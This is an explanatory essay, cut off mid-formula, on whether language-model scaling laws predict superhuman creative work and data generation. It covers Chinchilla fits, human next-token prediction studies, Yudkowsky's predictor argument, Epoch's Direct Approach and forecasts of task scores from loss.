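# Do scaling laws for language models predict superhuman performance in creative work and in generating training data?

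## What a scaling law measures

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the size of a model's prediction errors to its number of parameters (adjustable values), the amount of text it learned from and the computing power used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the first systematic laws of this kind for language. Hestness and others had reported similar regularities across deep learning in 2017, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). That paper also notes that there is no settled explanation of why the errors shrink along such regular curves. The laws summarise experiments, and nobody has derived them from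 a theory of language or intelligence.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, a scaling law, which is a formula for prediction error, might also forecast when models will write, reason or do research better than people. To judge whether it can, we need to know what it measures, which is rather narrow.

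### Loss and perplexity

Take the sentence "I really like chocolate", an example from Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and treat each word as one token. The model reads "I" and gives a probability to "really", then reads "I really" and gives one to "like", then reads "I really like" and gives one to "chocolate". If these probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.02, their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, so the least likely word adds the most to the loss. The model's loss on this sentence, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of the three, 2.30 nats. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. One that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of 10.8.

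Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^2.30, or about 10. As a rough guide, the model's uncertainty on this sentence was like that of a choice among ten equally likely words. Raschka warns against taking this comparison literally, since the uncertainty varies a great deal from one position to the next. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4.

Two losses are comparable only if they come from the same test text, cut into tokens in the same way. For models that cut text differently, researchers often convert the loss into bits per byte, the average number of bits a perfect coding scheme would need to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) did this for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, on news articles published a year after the models' release, so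 the models could not have memorised them. The version with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80 bits per byte, the 4-billion version 0.66 and the 14-billion version 0.60. On *Finnegans Wake*, which James Joyce wrote in a language largely of his own, the same models needed 2.11, 1.96 and 1.87. The larger models predicted both texts better, but the novel still took about three times as many bits per byte as the news.

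### The formula

The laws of Kaplan and colleagues are pure power laws, in which multiplying an input by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5% when data and computing power are plentiful. Increasing computing power a hundredfold cuts it by about a fifth if the extra power is used efficiently. The equations set no lower limit on the loss above zero, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that the curves must flatten out before reaching zero.

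Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the flattening into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because people's previous words don't fully determine their next ones. (A model with this loss would correctly predict how often people continue a passage in each possible way, but that alone doesn't determine how well it could write.) A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set how large the terms are, and the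 exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. These values give a size penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.94 nats.

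Multiplying both N and D by ten lowers the loss by about 6%, to 1.81, and perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. This takes a hundred times as much computation, because training requires roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Each token takes two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction.

This is a poor return in nats, but the reducible part of the loss has halved, from 0.247 to 0.124, and small differences in an average add up over a long text. A gap of 0.12 nats per token means the larger model assigns the actual wording of a 1,000-token passage a probability about 10^53 times higher. A small difference in loss can also accompany a sizeable difference in ability. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, took about as much computing power to train as Chinchilla, but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of training text. Its loss according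 to the formula is 1.99, just 0.06 above Chinchilla's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. Some of that gap may come from other changes in the training method, but the main design difference was the split between model size and data.

Hoffmann and colleagues had set out to find that split. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that, with ten times the computing power, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the training steps shrink over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for short and long runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained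 were also far smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues used.

### The corrected fit

The constants above are slightly wrong because the software that searched for them stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and the 2022 paper rounded the results too coarsely. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the same equation again. The new fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

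| Fit | Parameters and tokens | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.817 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

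The practical advice still holds, and the new constants make it more consistent. The old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. The two exponents are now nearly equal, from which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio hardly changes as compute budgets grow.

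The floor, the lowest loss possible under the formula, changes more. The new formula puts it at 1.817, just above the old formula's prediction of 1.814 for the larger model. The new floor also has a standard error of 0.03, which is large compared with the roughly 0.07 nats of reducible loss left for the larger model in the table. The equation is therefore a decent guide to how to allocate a training budget, but a shaky one to how close a big model is to perfect prediction.

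The equation is also less reliable the further one extrapolates. The largest model used in the fit had about 16 billion parameters, so even the figure for Chinchilla lies outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well the equation, fitted to runs that used little computing power, predicts the loss of runs that used more, and found that it did worse as the gap widened. The constants are also specific to one training method and one mixture of text, and developers keep changing both. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

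The 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately train a small model on much more text than the ratio recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict existing text. Developers then train the resulting base model further. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. There is no reference text to match, so the natural measure is the share of attempts that succeed.

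That measure follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. A power law fitted the results less stably than an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (H/C)^k)

Here C is the computing power used, R is the pass rate at that point, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and M is the ceiling the curve approaches. H is the computing power needed for half of the total gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours.

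The ceiling M, like the floor E, is a limit that a fitted curve approaches, but M depends on the training recipe more than E is supposed to. When Khatri and colleagues did the model's last calculation at higher numerical precision, M rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Because an engineering detail can shift it this much, the value of M is weak evidence about the limits of the approach in general.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that base models with lower loss consistently reached higher scores after the same amount of reinforcement learning. But a law about loss leaves out this later stage of training, which has grown quickly. According to figures cited by Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor, o1. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the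 blog Don't Worry About the Vase, puts the missing part at half the picture or more.

### Human level, creative work and training data

A model is at human level on a task if it does as well as a specified group of people, and superhuman if it does better. Loss alone doesn't include that comparison. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) reported scores on the MMLU benchmark of 34.5% for the average human rater, 67.6% for Chinchilla and an estimated 89.8% for human experts, so whether Chinchilla was superhuman depends on the group: it was well above the raters and far below the experts.

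A creative task is one whose result people judge on being both new and good, such as writing a short story. Neither a copy of a Chekhov story nor a page of random words would meet both criteria. A data-generating task is one whose output is used to train a model, such as writing a mathematics problem with a worked solution. The categories overlap, since a short story can also be used as training data. Reinforcement learning also counts as data generation, because the model learns from its own scored attempts.

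We can now ask two questions about scaling laws. The first is whether they predict that models will become superhuman at cognitive tasks, including creative ones. The second is whether models can produce training data that improves later models, or whether training on model output makes them worse.

The formula's data term connects creative work with generating training data. If the training text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens while the number of parameters grows without limit, the size penalty approaches zero but the data penalty stays at 0.163, and with the original constants the loss never gets below 1.85. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters would beat that if it also had ten times the text. Larger models therefore need more text, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla used.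 The supply of human text is finite, but if models can produce training data better than what people wrote, that supply stops being a limit, and superhuman work at one stage becomes training data for the next.

The formula cannot predict whether that would happen, because D only counts tokens. A trillion tokens of careful proofs and a trillion tokens of spam give the same value of D. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that they expected larger datasets to help only if the text was of high quality. They fitted their constants, including the floor, to models trained on text written almost entirely by people, and different training text would need a new fit. A model could produce any number of tokens by rewording its own training text, while adding little that the originals did not already contain. A model's output is worth training on only if it contains something both new and good, which is also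 the standard for a creative task.

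## Where human performance lies on the loss curve

The formula for the loss has no term for human performance. To place people on the curve, someone would have to measure their loss on the same text, split into the same tokens. A model assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens at every position, and no person can do that. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that we never observe people's loss, only how well they do at tasks.

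Pooling many people's guesses gives only coarse probabilities. In the cloze task, a standard method in psychology, volunteers fill in the next word of a sentence, and the share who choose a word serves as its probability. With 40 volunteers, the smallest share above zero is 2.5%. A word that nobody guessed gets a probability of zero, which makes its loss infinite. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) examined why models' probabilities are better than cloze responses at predicting how much effort people spend processing each word. It found evidence that models do better because they give finer-grained probabilities, distinguish between words with similar meanings, and assign accurate probabilities to rare words.

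### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time instead of asking for probabilities. The subject chose from the 26 letters and the space, and learned the correct character after each guess. In a passage about a dimly lit room, the subject got 89 of 129 characters right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible.

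In another version, the subject kept guessing until he found the right letter. On a passage about a motorcycle with no reverse gear, 79 of 102 letters took one guess, 8 took two, and 8 took more than five. Writing down the number of guesses for each letter turns the text into a list of numbers, most of them ones. The list keeps all the information in the text, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into the text. The frequencies of the numbers can therefore be used to estimate the entropy of English, the average number of bits of information in each letter.

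They only narrow it down to a range, though. Suppose a subject's first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. Perhaps every letter was an 80-20 choice, which carries 0.72 bits. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the other 40% were coin flips, half of which the subject called correctly. That would give the same frequencies but only 0.4 bits per letter. Shannon proved that the entropy F lies between these two extremes:

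Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of letters that an ideal guesser gets right on guess i. Shannon used passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. When the subject had about 100 preceding letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

This range is an estimate of the entropy of English based on a person's guesses, though people often quote it as the human level of prediction. The upper figure comes closest to a human score. It is roughly what the subject would have scored if all his first guesses had carried one fixed probability, all his second guesses another, and so on. To score near 0.6, he would also have had to know how confident to be about each letter, which the experiment didn't test.

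Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* later used models with known entropies to find where the true value tends to fall between Shannon's bounds, and estimated the entropy of English at 1.1 bits per character or less. Shannon had thought that more than about 100 letters of context would hardly help predict the next letter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many texts the entropy keeps falling until the context reaches at least 10,000 characters. An estimate of human performance based on 100 letters of context is therefore a poor match for the loss of a model that can use thousands of tokens.

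### An extrapolation from GPT-3

Mahoney also believed that predicting text as well as a person does would amount to solving artificial intelligence. Branwen (2020) based a forecast on a similar idea in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay published soon after OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, GPT-3. Branwen took 0.7 bits per character as the human level, which is near the bottom of Shannon's range.

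Branwen argued that the last fractions of a bit of loss matter most. A model first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. Each of these steps cuts the loss a lot, but later steps cut it much less. If a sentence says that Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things, any reader sees the mistake. Yet a model that always gets such pronouns right lowers its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that picks them at random. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Branwen reasoned that if people are still 0.4 bits ahead, that gap must contain nearly everything we call understanding.

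To estimate when models would close the gap, Branwen used a power law fitted to the GPT-3 family:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is the amount of computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of work at 10^15 operations per second). GPT-3 took 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. Branwen guessed that people make about half as much error as GPT-3, which would put human-level loss at 0.86. Reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, they would reach it in 2027. If developers instead waited for the price to fall from about $10 trillion to about $1 billion, they would reach it in 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible.

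The arithmetic is correct, but there was almost no evidence for the guess that people make half of GPT-3's error. One source was an OpenAI statement, given without a reference, that people have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on a test of guessing single words from a broad context. Another was a 2017 paper by Shen and others, which estimated a human perplexity of 12 on news text. Branwen described this estimate as highly extrapolated. The researchers derived it from volunteers' ratings of how human various sentences sounded, without having anyone predict words. They fitted a curve to the ratings and the perplexities of the language models of the time, then extended it far beyond the best model, to the point where the ratings would match those of human sentences.

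The units were another problem. In a LessWrong thread, *Where is human level on text prediction*, one participant converted GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token into bits per character, assuming four characters per token, and got 0.62, which is better than the human level of 0.7. Depending on the conversion, GPT-3 had either passed the human level or needed about two million times more computing power to reach it.

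According to the same thread, this mattered because GPT-3 plainly did not reason as well as people. If it already predicted text as well as they did, a model could reach the human level of loss without the abilities that were supposed to come with it, and that level would lose most of its value for forecasting them.

### People against models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compares how well people and models predict the same text. It uses two games, both with passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

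In one game, 60 people went through a passage typing the token they thought most likely to come next, and saw the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses, and the average player was right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. The smallest model in the comparison, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

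Some of the gap may come from the odd way models split text into tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. But this filter also tended to remove rare names, which models know better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the splitting. The general result still fits an earlier one. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, Goldstein and others had 50 people predict the words of a podcast, and the people's pooled guesses were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

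The other game was designed to estimate people's perplexity, because language models aren't trained to pick the most likely token. Each of 54 players saw a passage of up to 120 tokens and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Players chose one of 11 levels, from 1% to 99%, to show how confident they were that a given candidate was the real one.

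Such answers give ratios between probabilities, which are enough to calculate the player's implied probability for the true token. If a player thinks the true token is twice as likely as one alternative and four times as likely as the only other one, the three tokens' probabilities relative to the true token's are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. These add up to 1.75, so the implied probability of the true token is 1/1.75, or 57%. With a real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 questions per position, so the researchers instead used about ten alternatives drawn from GPT-2 small, which mostly produces likely tokens, and weighted the answers to correct for this sampling.

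Players could have gained by spotting which candidate looked machine-made, so the researchers weighted the scores. Players earned points based on the logarithm of their stated confidence in the correct token, with zero points for answering 50%. The researchers multiplied these points by the probability that GPT-2 small had given that token. With this weighting, players do best by reporting how likely each token is as a continuation, regardless of where it came from.

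People did worse than both GPT-2 small and the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. The exact figure for human perplexity is unreliable. Sampling so few alternatives makes any predictor look better than it is, while the coarse confidence levels, a scoring rule that some players found confusing and people's general difficulty with probabilities make humans look worse. Shlegeris and colleagues thought that some people might beat models of this size with enough practice, but that even the best would very probably lose to much larger ones.

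Models have become much better since then. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that they now predict words too well to serve as models of human reading, because they remember far more of what they read in training and retain far more of the preceding text than people do.

### Why better prediction is not better writing

GPT-2 small predicted the next token better than people did, but the text it wrote soon became incoherent. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires the right probability for all of them. Some of a model's low loss comes from patterns no reader would notice, such as how often a news site puts a photo credit after the first paragraph, and some comes from knowing a vast number of names and facts.

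Reasoning affects the average loss much less. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on following an argument, and that a person gives the right token a probability of 90% there while a model gives it 1%. The model's loss on that token is 4.5 nats higher than the person's, which adds 0.0045 nats per token over the whole passage. The model still has a lower average loss than the person if it does just 0.01 nats better on each of the other 999 tokens. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's 2022 follow-up, likewise says that facts reduce the loss a lot, while reasoning only rarely helps to predict the next token.

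*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly concludes that a model can beat people at predicting web text and still plan badly, and that it may win partly because it can store much more general knowledge. The worry in the LessWrong thread was therefore justified. Models passed people at prediction while they were still poor writers and reasoners, so we can infer little from when that happened about when they would match people at anything else.

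People have two positions on the loss scale. They predict text worse than a model with 117 million parameters does, but as writers they are at the lowest possible loss, because their own writing determines that minimum. Larger models fall between these two positions, and it is more useful to ask what happens as they approach the minimum.

### Imitation and prediction

Text drawn from a model at the loss floor would have the same distribution as human text, including its mistakes. The blogger nost's draft essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) describes much of the prediction task as working out which mistakes the current writer is likely to make and then making them. A model that perfectly predicted a beginner's chess notes would play like a beginner when asked to continue them. On this view, the limit of the scaling law is imitation. We might use the curve to predict when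 models will write like people, but no point on it corresponds to writing better than people.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, objects that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it did. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer starts with 83 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8051, 83, 97". A model reading from left to right sees 8051 first and has to find the factors. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an actress who can predict exactly which errors a person will make, and plays that person by making them, need not be as error-prone as the person is.

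A published table of experimental results is a fairer test, because such tables are common in the scientific literature. Suppose a paper on a new drug describes the trial in its methods section, then reports in a table that 41% of the treated patients improved. The researchers copied that number from their results, but a model that has read only as far as the methods section has to predict it. If the model treats 100 whole percentages as equally likely, it loses 4.6 nats on the number. An expert who can narrow the outcome to 20 equally likely values loses 3.0, and a predictor who can narrow it to five loses 1.6. Pretraining rewards narrowing the outcome from 20 values to five even if no person can do it, so Yudkowsky is right that the pressure to improve does not stop at the human level.

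The imitation argument is right about what the model writes by default. Ask the same model for a paper about a drug trial, and it will fill the table with a number drawn from its own forecast. The paper may look just like a real one, but nobody ran the trial. To benefit from the model's unusual foresight, someone has to give it the plan of a real trial and read off its probabilities. (There are other ways for a model to exceed its sources, which a later section covers.)

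Such foresight also lowers the loss very little. Cutting the loss on one number in a 10,000-token paper by 1.4 nats lowers the average by 0.00014 nats per token, while Chinchilla's total reducible loss is 0.247 nats per token. nost accepts that a perfect language model would have a large fraction of all human abilities, but suggests that most of the important ones could appear only when the loss is very close to its floor, closer than any realistic increase in scale would bring it.

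We can't tell from a fitted law whether that is so. For example, if a text gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, the primes contain no randomness, and a perfect predictor would have no loss on them. But if none of the models used in the fit can factor the product, they all have about the same loss on those digits as on random ones, and the fit includes that loss in E. The fitted value of E therefore combines true randomness with patterns that were too hard for every model tested.

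Critics in the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that examples of extremely hard predictions give no reason to think real models will ever manage them. Yudkowsky replied that the post was only meant to rebut the claim that training on human text cannot take a model beyond human ability. The post does rebut that claim, but it doesn't forecast whether real models will exceed human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes a compatible distinction between the job that training gives a system and what the system is.

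### The Direct Approach

If the loss floor corresponds to human writing, a model's distance from that floor, its reducible loss, should indicate how closely its text resembles human writing. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) turned this idea into a forecasting method that the research organisation Epoch calls the Direct Approach. The method converts reducible loss into the amount of text a judge needs to tell a model from a person.

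An ideal judge knows the probability p that human writers give to each next token and the probability q that the model gives to it. The judge starts reading a passage with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote it. If people would use the next word 10% of the time and the model would use it 5% of the time, the odds in favour of a human author double. Each token multiplies the odds by p/q, which adds ln(p/q) to their logarithm.

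When a person did write the passage, the average amount added per token is

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It also equals the model's loss minus the entropy of human text, because the loss is the average of −ln q and the entropy is the average of −ln p. If E in the scaling law really is the entropy of human text, D is the reducible loss. So the reducible loss is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gets.

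The judge needs about 4.6 nats of evidence (ln 100) to reach odds of 100 to 1. At Chinchilla's 0.247 nats per token, that takes about 19 tokens, roughly one sentence. A hundred times as much computation halves the reducible loss, so the judge then needs about 37 tokens. With the corrected constants, the judge needs about 29 tokens for Chinchilla and 67 with a hundred times the computation.

Real judges are slower than the ideal judge because they miss most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person's log-odds move more slowly than the ideal judge's by a constant factor. Their best guess, averaged from estimates by Epoch's staff, ranged from about 10 to 290 (the 15th and 85th percentiles). With a factor of 50, an expert would need more than 900 tokens to identify Chinchilla. They proposed measuring the factor by having readers uncover a text word by word and stop as soon as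 they are 90% sure who wrote it.

The forecast then depends on how long a model must go undetected. For chess, Barnett and Besiroglu suggest 250 moves. Most games end sooner, so if a grandmaster needs that many moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program should be about as good as a grandmaster. For work that would transform the economy, their guesses ran from about 3,000 to about 140,000 tokens. *Now this is forecasting*, an Effective Altruism Forum post explaining the method, notes that Epoch chose scientific work as its benchmark because software that could automate science would be transformative.

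For example, if the length is 10,000 tokens and the slowdown is 50, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.023 nats. That would take about four million times the computing power used to train Chinchilla according to the original constants, and about 50,000 times according to the corrected ones. The correction hardly changes the predicted loss of existing models, but it changes this forecast almost a hundredfold. The slowdown, the required length and improvements in training methods add further uncertainty.

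Even if all these numbers were right, the method would give only an upper bound on the computing power needed for human-level work. Its central assumption is that a model is at least as competent as a person if nobody can tell their work apart. But as Barnett and Besiroglu note, a program can be very good at Go and still be easy to tell from a human player. Models may therefore reach human-level competence long before they become indistinguishable from people.

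The assumption is weakest where the real work happens outside the text. A model can invent a table of drug results so statistically perfect that even a judge who knows exactly how such tables usually look cannot reject it, but the model still hasn't done the researchers' work. The method is more reliable for tasks such as writing a program or a proof, where the finished text is the work and a judge with the right tools can check it. The method also compares the model only with the people who wrote the text. A model that passes for the average author of web pages does not necessarily match a good scientist, and the constants come from general text rather than scientific papers.

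The loss also differs from the judge's task because developers measure it on passages that people wrote, while the judge may be reading a passage that the model wrote, in which each new token follows the model's own earlier ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, summarising an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives the example of a chess analysis in which the model writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't. The model then continues as if the queen were gone, and the analysis drifts further from anything a person would write. When the model writes the passage, the average evidence per token is Σ q ln(q/p), which can be much larger than the reducible loss. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem in practice because it trains models on text they have produced, but it also moves them away from the distribution that the scaling law describes.

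The Direct Approach cannot extend to superhuman work, because it measures only distance from human text. A chess program that plays far better than any grandmaster can be distinguished from one within a few moves, as can a program that plays far worse, so both get a low score. A model with zero reducible loss has the best possible score, and any change to its output, even an improvement, lowers it.

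## Predicting task scores from loss

People and models can take the same exam, although we can't plot them on the same loss curve. If we could forecast a model's exam score before training, we could also forecast when models would outscore a given group of people.

Researchers usually forecast a large model's task score by training a series of small models and fitting two curves to their results. The first curve predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data, and the second predicts the score from the loss. Researchers put the large model's planned size and data into the first curve, then put the resulting loss into the second.

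### The model ladder

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this on two models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens of text and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They based their forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training all 16 took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the two target models. The largest of the 16 runs used about 2 × 10^21 operations, and the target models used roughly 80 and 200 times as many.

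The loss here is narrower than the average loss over web text. In one question from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, a woman is trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and the model has to pick the most sensible of four continuations. The right one is that she gets the dog wet and it runs off again. The task loss is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode that continuation, given the start of the scene. The model's answer is the continuation that needs the fewest bits per byte.

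For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues used the Chinchilla equation, with its constants fitted separately for each task. The second step uses an S-curve, which can be written as

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L is the task loss, b is the score of a very weak model, a + b is the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets the curve's steepness. They fitted the curve to about 1,400 pairs of loss and score, most of them from checkpoints saved during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and a perfect score, which keeps the curve sensible on tasks where the small models have barely begun to improve.

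| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
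| ARC-Easy (school science) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts for the first four tasks were within about 2 points of the actual scores. The MMLU forecast is the most impressive, because the largest ladder model scored only about 35%, and guessing gives 25%. The average error on the other four tasks was 6.9 points.

Chance explains some of the misses. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, which gives its scores a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 0.4 for MMLU's 14,042. But the errors of 8 to 11 points on the two ARC tests are far too large to be due to chance. On those tests, the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the score for a given loss, so the two errors added up. Bhagia and colleagues found that the second step tended to fail on tasks where the largest ladder model's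 loss fluctuated between checkpoints (a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks), which makes this fluctuation a useful warning sign.

The prediction error also depends on which loss is used. Using loss on general web text instead of task loss reduced the error for the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge from 17% of the actual score to 1.4%, but raised it for the 13-billion-parameter model on MMLU from 0.7% to 5%. It is hard to know which loss to trust before training the large model. Predictions also got worse when the ladder used less computing power. With only 0.1% of the computing power of the 7-billion-parameter model, the MMLU error grew from 1.3% to about 12%.

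### Why scores follow an S-curve

On a multiple-choice question, a model gets credit only once it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one. Early reductions in loss therefore leave the score near chance. Later, the right option becomes the most probable on many questions at around the same time, and the score climbs quickly. It flattens again when the model has few questions left to get right.

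In a hypothetical four-option test, the task loss has a floor of 0.4, and its reducible part halves with each hundredfold increase in computing power. The score ranges from 25% to 100%, with its midpoint at a loss of 0.8 and a steepness k of 10.

| Computing power | Task loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 63% |
| 1 million | 0.6 | 91% |
| 100 million | 0.5 | 96% |

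The first increase cuts the loss by 0.8 and raises the score by one point. The second cuts the loss by 0.4 and raises the score by 36 points. The loss follows a power law throughout, but someone watching only the score would see almost no change and then a large jump.

All-or-nothing marking has a similar effect. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, every step has to be right, and mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 12% of the tasks. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. At 80% per step it would complete about 1%, which is hard to tell from zero on a test with a hundred problems. Marks for individual steps would have shown steady progress all along. (Real models sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the numbers are only a rough guide.)

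Researchers call an ability emergent if small models seem to lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer and others (2023) argued that this apparent jump can be an artefact of how a test is scored, while Du and others (2024) tied some jumps to thresholds in the loss (both are recounted in Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). A smoother scoring method makes the jump easier to predict, but the jump can still matter. Someone who needs all 20 steps of a task done correctly has little use for a model that gets each step right 80% of the time and a lot of use for one that does so 99% of the time.

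Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the loss and predict the score directly from computing power C:

−ln Q = A / C^α

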